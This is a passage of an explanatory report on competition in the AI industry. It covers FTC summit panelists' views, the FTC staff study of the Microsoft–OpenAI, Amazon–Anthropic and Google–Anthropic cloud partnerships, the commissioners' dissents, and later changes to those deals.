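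His experience is good evidence but may not be typical. Databricks had about 10,000 corporate customers, so cloud companies had a strong reason to call him, and a three-person startup can't expect the same attention.

Frankle also described drawbacks of competition. Labs that once published their methods now kept them secret, partly to deny them to rivals and partly because nobody knew how courts would treat training data. Companies were also in a hurry. Meta had put its Llama 2 model through 14 rounds of testing, human feedback and updates, which Frankle estimated could take three to six months. He thought a small startup would be tempted to spend less time on that work.

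Kak, of the AI Now Institute, argued that a lack of data keeps newcomers out. Free text is plentiful online, she said, but the valuable data is either carefully checked and labeled by people or drawn from specialized records in fields such as medicine and finance. Large technology companies have a decade of data about their users and the money to buy or improve more. The questions people type into chatbots reveal more about those users.

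Frankle partly agreed. He said hand-labeled data was among the most expensive inputs to a model, but that open developers had built competitive models from public sources such as Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. Public data may therefore be enough to enter the business, while hand-labeled data helps a company make a better product than its competitors.

Palazzolo thought investors were an obstacle to competition because they avoided startups that competed with OpenAI, or that worked in an area it might enter later, and favored founders who had worked at OpenAI or Google. This was especially hard on startups trying to replace the transformer, the design behind most leading language models. These startups might have challenged the leaders, but they needed patient investors, and some investors had become less willing to invest after early AI bets went badly. Such caution is fairly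 normal after a funding frenzy, though, and doesn't show that OpenAI did anything wrong.

### How much do open models help?

Frankle said he hated the term "open source" for AI models because it treats access and transparency as the same thing. An open-weight model gives people access to its weights. Transparency means people know how the developer built the model, including what data went in. Llama 2 was open-weight but not very transparent. GPT-4 customers could only send questions and get answers.

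Most of the competitive benefit comes from access. A business with its own copy of a model can choose where to run it and control the cost, and doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Transparency is more useful to researchers and to anyone checking a model for bias.

Kak warned that open models were no substitute for action elsewhere in the stack, because their developers still depend on the same few suppliers of computing and data. She was right, since a startup with a free model still has to rent a server to run it.

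Palazzolo doubted that open developers could match the most advanced models, given how much money OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had. Frankle couldn't see how companies would keep giving away models that cost tens of millions of dollars. He also said that a free model from a large company could be a disaster for a startup trying to sell its own.

### The case against paid licenses for data

Doctorow, the novelist and activist, warned against the popular idea that AI companies should have to license all the content they train on. He said creative workers sell to very few buyers: five big publishers, four studios and three record labels. If the law gave workers the right to license their work for AI training, those buyers would demand that right as a condition of the job. He compared granting it to "giving bullied school kids extra lunch money". The buyers would then license the work to an AI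 company, which could still build a model that replaced the workers.

Licensing would also favor rich AI companies. Doctorow mentioned Apple offering $50 million to news organizations, which few startups could match. Kak expected large companies to push publishers for exclusive deals, which would shut out even rivals that could afford to pay.

Doctorow's argument is more convincing about competition than about workers. Workers might do better than he expected if a union could bargain for a share of the fees, but it is hard to see how a small developer would gain from a large new expense. He preferred privacy and labor laws that target the harm directly, including a federal privacy law that would let people sue.

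### Four remedies, and an objection to "more clouds"

Sitaraman ended the first panel with four remedies that governments have used in other industries:

- Structural separation limits the lines of business a company may enter, so that a cloud provider might not be allowed to sell its own models.
- Non-discrimination rules make a company offer similar prices and terms to everyone, including its rivals.
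- Transparency rules make it disclose those terms.
- Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch between providers.

The British changes mostly belong to the last group, which alters a company's structure the least. They don't address Quinn's complaint, which would require transparency about who gets chips. Microsoft's software prices are a better case for non-discrimination. Sitaraman called separation clean and easy to administer, and it would remove the reason for self-preferencing. But a broad version could stop Amazon and Google from making chips that compete with Nvidia's, and the panel ended before anyone discussed that risk.

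In *Is “More Clouds” the Future We Want?* (2024), Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who studies the computing industry, objected to Rauchwerk's wish for 10,000 American cloud companies. People she had interviewed in the industry said that each cloud had its own niche, so many customers might stay even if switching were easy. One compared switching to baking a pizza on a stove, which is possible, but people prefer an oven for good reasons.

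Her point about switching is good, and the CMA later found that differences between clouds were themselves a barrier. It is less effective against Rauchwerk, who wanted the 10,000 clouds to specialize in different kinds of work, such as synthetic biology, and so wasn't assuming they would be interchangeable. Cath's practical objection is harder to answer, since data centers are very expensive and interest rates were high.

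Cath also argued that having more companies would not mean less environmental harm. Microsoft used 6.4 million cubic meters of water in 2022, and dividing the same business among thousands of companies wouldn't necessarily reduce the total. Cheaper computing could even increase it. But she conceded that it might be unfair to blame the FTC for lacking the tools to deal with this, and high cloud prices would be a poor substitute for an environmental policy.

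## What did the partnerships study announced at the summit find?

Khan told the summit that the study would examine whether AI partnerships let dominant firms exert undue influence or gain privileged access. A year later, FTC staff reported on the three largest cloud providers, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. In return, the providers got equity, a share of revenue, large spending commitments from the developers, and extensive access to information about their technology and finances. The providers' influence over the developers varied. Staff did not decide whether the partnerships were illegal or had harmed competition.

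### Why the FTC wanted the study

Slaughter gave the most specific reason. She told viewers that large technology companies were structuring AI investments to avoid premerger notification, according to the FTC transcript. She said a deal can violate antitrust law even if nobody has to report it. She also worried about a market of a few firms whose only competitors depended on them.

She named no deal, but Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic show how a large deal can go ahead without a filing. Both companies reportedly hold non-voting shares. The notification rules cover voting shares, so a company can generally buy billions of dollars' worth of non-voting shares without notifying regulators. That doesn't prove that Amazon or Google chose non-voting shares to avoid the FTC. Such shares also give an investor less control, which a regulator would normally welcome.

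The commissioners voted 3-0 to send the orders, which went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They covered the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to respond. In its announcement, the FTC listed five kinds of information it wanted:

- the agreements themselves and the strategic reasons for them
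- their practical effects, including decisions about new products, oversight rights and regular meetings
- analyses of how the deals would affect competition, market shares and expansion
- competition for the resources that generative AI needs
- anything the companies had given to other governments asking about the same subjects

### What the cloud providers got for their money

Staff published their findings on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, as the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They had evidence from the companies through September 2024. The main amounts were already public:

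| AI partnership | Reported investment | Reported spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The new material came from internal documents. Staff removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote only that something was true of "at least one" partnership. The findings are hard to use because a reader usually can't tell which company did what.

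All three cloud providers stood to gain if their partners became more valuable, and they had rights to some of the partners' revenue. OpenAI had reportedly capped Microsoft's share of its profits at $92 billion. Some of the companies recognized that a cloud provider might one day buy its partner outright, but others were less receptive to this.

The cloud partners' control over developers varied more. At least one developer had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. This restriction helped the cloud provider's customers but stopped the developer from using earlier access or a better model to attract customers to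 its own service.

The developers benefited too. They got computing at discounts that were sometimes much larger than advertised, although staff didn't know how these compared with discounts other big customers negotiated privately. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Developers also got engineering help and could sell their models to businesses that already used the partner's cloud.

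### How circular spending works

The spending commitments are the most unusual part of the deals. Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had reportedly invested. It also committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment. FTC staff called this circular spending because much of the investor's money comes back as payment for computing.

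In a hypothetical deal, a cloud provider pays $1 billion for a tenth of a startup, and the startup promises to spend $800 million on that provider's cloud over four years. Supplying the computing costs the provider $500 million. After four years the provider has paid out $1.5 billion and received $800 million, so it is down $700 million instead of the $1 billion it invested. It has also reported $800 million in sales, and it still owns a tenth of the startup.

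Suppose a smaller cloud company offers the same computing for 10% less. The startup could save $80 million by switching, but it has already promised the business to its investor.

Such a deal may suit both partners. The startup gets computing power it would have had to buy anyway, and the provider takes less risk. One cloud provider in the study noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Cloud companies that can't afford to invest billions of dollars in their customers are the most likely to lose out.

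The internal documents suggest that the spending commitments were connected to the investments. One cloud provider listed the chance to win a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one of the five companies had said publicly that its spending commitments were separate from its investment and that different teams had negotiated them.

### The three "areas to watch"

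In the background chapter, staff describe the industry using the same layers of the AI stack as the summit program. After reviewing the contracts, staff named three areas to watch. Each resembles a concern that panelists had raised, but the panelists can't have inspired the study, because Khan announced it before any of them spoke.

FTC staff obscured this in a post on publication day. They listed the summit among the events where people had voiced concerns, then said such concerns had led to the study. They also presented Palazzolo's story about a startup as a complaint about the partnerships, but in the transcript the startup's problem is that OpenAI had announced a competing product.

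**Access to computing and talent.** Quinn had complained that nobody outside Nvidia and the big cloud providers knew who got scarce chips, or why. The study revealed a little about this. One cloud provider wrote internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods and that couldn't commit to long contracts.

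These documents are better evidence of a shortage than anything Quinn could offer as an outsider. They don't show that a provider withheld chips to protect its AI partner; staff raised that only as a possibility. A provider short of chips might well favor its largest customers even if it had no stake in them.

The evidence on talent came mostly from deals outside the study. In March 2024 Microsoft made a deal with the startup Inflection, whose chief executive then became head of Microsoft AI. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI that summer. In such deals, a large company reportedly hires a startup's experts and pays to license its technology without buying the company. These deals may be more relevant to Slaughter's worry about notification than the three partnerships are, because the startup can lose its leaders while formally remaining independent.

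Van den Brande had described how egress fees, technical work and discounts discourage ordinary customers from switching clouds. Switching is harder still for AI developers that use Amazon's or Google's own AI chips, which are available only on those companies' clouds. A developer that leaves also has to change chips and rewrite the software that works directly with them.

Staff had less evidence of how long a move takes. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Seventeen months later, a change to OpenAI's public code was labeled "move to azure", and staff inferred that the move was still under way. But the change was to the code for GPT-2, by then an old model, which OpenAI may have been in no hurry to move.

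**Sensitive information.** The partners shared much of this information openly, through contracts, meetings and engineers who worked inside the partner's company. Rauchwerk had feared that cloud companies would get it by spying on their customers' work. One of the five companies called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology. One cloud provider received weekly revenue trends, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure.

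The developers had agreed to this, but all three cloud providers were building models that could compete with their partners'. At least one had access to its partner's model output and planned to train its own models on it. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Staff also pointed out that the developers had few other sources of so much money and computing power, which makes their consent less reassuring.

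Rauchwerk's fear fits the cloud providers' model stores better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer customers models from many developers alongside their own. At least one of them tracks how often customers choose its models over other companies' and uses the numbers in business decisions. This tracking can affect developers that never signed a partnership. The practice isn't necessarily harmful. Supermarkets do much the same when they study sales before launching a store brand, which can give shoppers a cheaper product.

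Kak had raised a slightly different concern, asking whether large companies would share their data advantages with the startups they invested in and so create a new kind of dependence. Staff found that at least one developer had sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products.

### The partial dissent

The two Republican commissioners supported releasing the report, but both dissented from Section 5, which contains the areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry or even about the partnerships. He noted that staff had called the effect on competition "beyond the scope of this report". He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

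He was right about the predictions. Staff had demanded documents only from the five companies in the deals, and acknowledged that they would need facts from others in the market to judge the effect on competition. For example, a rival cloud company could have said whether it had lost AI customers because of the exclusivity terms, and a startup whether it had been unable to get chips while a provider's partner had plenty.

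But a reader who took his advice would miss some of the best evidence, because the documents about GPU hoarding, startups that couldn't get chips and the risk of "cloning" all appear in Section 5. Staff could have answered most of his objection by moving that evidence into the factual part and cutting the guesses.

There is also a good case for publishing the questions. A 6(b) study can help an agency decide what to investigate next, and staff were open about how much they didn't know. In their post, staff asked how cloud providers share information among their investment, AI and cloud teams, and whether the providers steer customers toward their own models. Investigators could answer both questions with more documents. A full analysis would have taken longer, and the partnerships were changing fast. Ferguson himself accepted that the study may have had to be done quickly.

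In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak praised the report for describing the partnerships in more detail than the public had seen before. She suggested that the FTC might next examine whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. She cited no contract with such terms, so her suggestion was at least as speculative as the section she opposed, though she offered it as a subject for research, roughly as staff had done with that section.

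The commissioners disagreed less here than they had over the Rytr settlement. Ferguson's view was consistent with Khan's. He wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC had to prevent those companies from weakening that challenge by controlling AI developers.

### Who remained at the FTC

In March 2025 President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, two of the three commissioners who had voted for the study. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In his letters, Trump instead wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued, but Bedoya later left the case to look for other work.

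On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that the limits on firing FTC commissioners violated the president's constitutional authority (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). A president can now fire a commissioner over a policy disagreement, so the White House has more influence over what the FTC does about AI partnerships than it did when Khan announced the study.

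### Reviews in Europe

Other regulators were also looking at these deals. In late 2023, Britain's CMA asked for comments on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, a step that comes before any formal investigation. In January 2024, the European Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might be reviewable under EU merger rules. France's competition authority opened a broader inquiry into generative AI the next month.

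The CMA went further in 2024, opening merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It had closed all three by the time FTC staff published their report. This offers only limited reassurance about the deals, because the CMA must first decide whether the investor gained enough influence for the deal to count as a merger. A partnership can fall outside the merger rules and still affect competition.

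### How the partnerships changed

Microsoft and OpenAI's exclusive relationship loosened in stages after the report was published. Four days later, on January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, would remain exclusive to Azure. Microsoft also kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology and its share of revenue under a contract that ran through 2030.

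That October, OpenAI announced that it could offer products other than its API on any cloud and develop some products with other companies. Microsoft could now pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) alone or with other partners.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI ended the remaining cloud exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI.

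By June, Microsoft was turning to advanced models of its own and could compete directly with OpenAI (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). Staff had this situation in mind when they raised concerns about sensitive information, since Microsoft had had access to OpenAI's technology for years. This doesn't prove that Microsoft used what it learned from OpenAI to build its models. Customers may also benefit from another strong developer to choose from.

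The changes weaken the fear that the contracts would lock OpenAI in permanently. But OpenAI had far more bargaining power than most startups, and it remained a very large customer of Microsoft. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. At that rate, the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had reportedly invested by late 2024 would last about four months, so most of the money must come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

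Amazon, one of those investors, completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report of July 31, 2026, summarized in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI then had two competing cloud providers among its backers, as Anthropic had since 2023. That gives a developer more choice of where to buy computing. But Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, so one cloud provider had invested in both developers in the FTC's study.
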